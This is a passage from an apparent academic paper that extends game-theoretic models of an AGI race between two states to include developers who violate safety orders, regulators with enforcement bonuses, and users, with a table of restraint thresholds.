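Models of the race have the reverse gap. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) criticise such models for neglecting users and the rest of society. They leave open when users' decisions to trust and adopt AI would slow a risky race and when they would speed it up. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) comes somewhat closer to filling the gap by including a voluntary regulator in its race model, but it leaves open what happens if national programmes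 in the United States and China bypass that regulator. We know of no model that combines users, developers and regulators with a race between two states.

Joining the models would require linking compliance at home to danger abroad. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses is perfectly safe and one that races has a safety level of 0.85. Suppose that a state can only order its developers to be careful, and that a third of them violate the order, as they do under the smaller bonus. If danger rises in proportion to violations, the state's safety level is 0.95. We extended the formulas to two such states with equal capability, a winner's advantage of 1 and a technological uncertainty of 0.1.

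| Share of developers who violate the order | Safety level of a state that holds back | Loss-of-control cost needed for mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.59 |
| One tenth | 0.985 | 1.70 |
| One third | 0.95 | 2.00 |

Poor enforcement in both countries makes restraint harder to sustain, because holding back then removes less of the danger. Two governments with a loss-of-control cost of 1.8 could sustain restraint if their regulators received the larger bonus, but not if they received the smaller one. Averaging over developers probably understates the problem, since the danger a country creates may depend on its least careful leading company.

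So far, adding domestic actors has only changed a parameter. A single-actor model with a safety level of 0.95 for restraint gives the same thresholds, and the domestic model only adds an explanation of where that figure comes from. The prediction would change only if the rival also influenced the regulator.

Abiri documents the use of China as an argument against regulation, which could supply that influence. If a Chinese advance led Congress to cut the regulator's net bonus from 1.5 to 0.4, enforcement would cost more than it earned and would collapse. American developers would race even though official policy was still restraint. To China, this would look much the same as a decision by Washington to race. But the remedy would be different, because Washington could restore restraint by protecting the regulator's budget, without any new promise from China.

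The full combination would be unwieldy. The version with a bonus has nine parameters, the one with repeated checking has eleven, and the one with commentators has thirteen. Using the nine-parameter version for each of two countries and adding the five quantities in Roussel and colleagues' model makes 23, before the modeller adds any links between them. Trying just three values for each would take about 94 billion runs, and no record of AI races could show which values were right.

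A smaller combination could still be useful, because the race depends on the regulator only through the share of developers who violate. When all users trust, that share depends only on the ratio of the enforcement cost to the net bonus, so a modeller could replace nine parameters per country with that ratio. In principle, a modeller could use budgets and contracts to find what a thorough safety test costs a regulator and what the regulator gains by reporting a failure.
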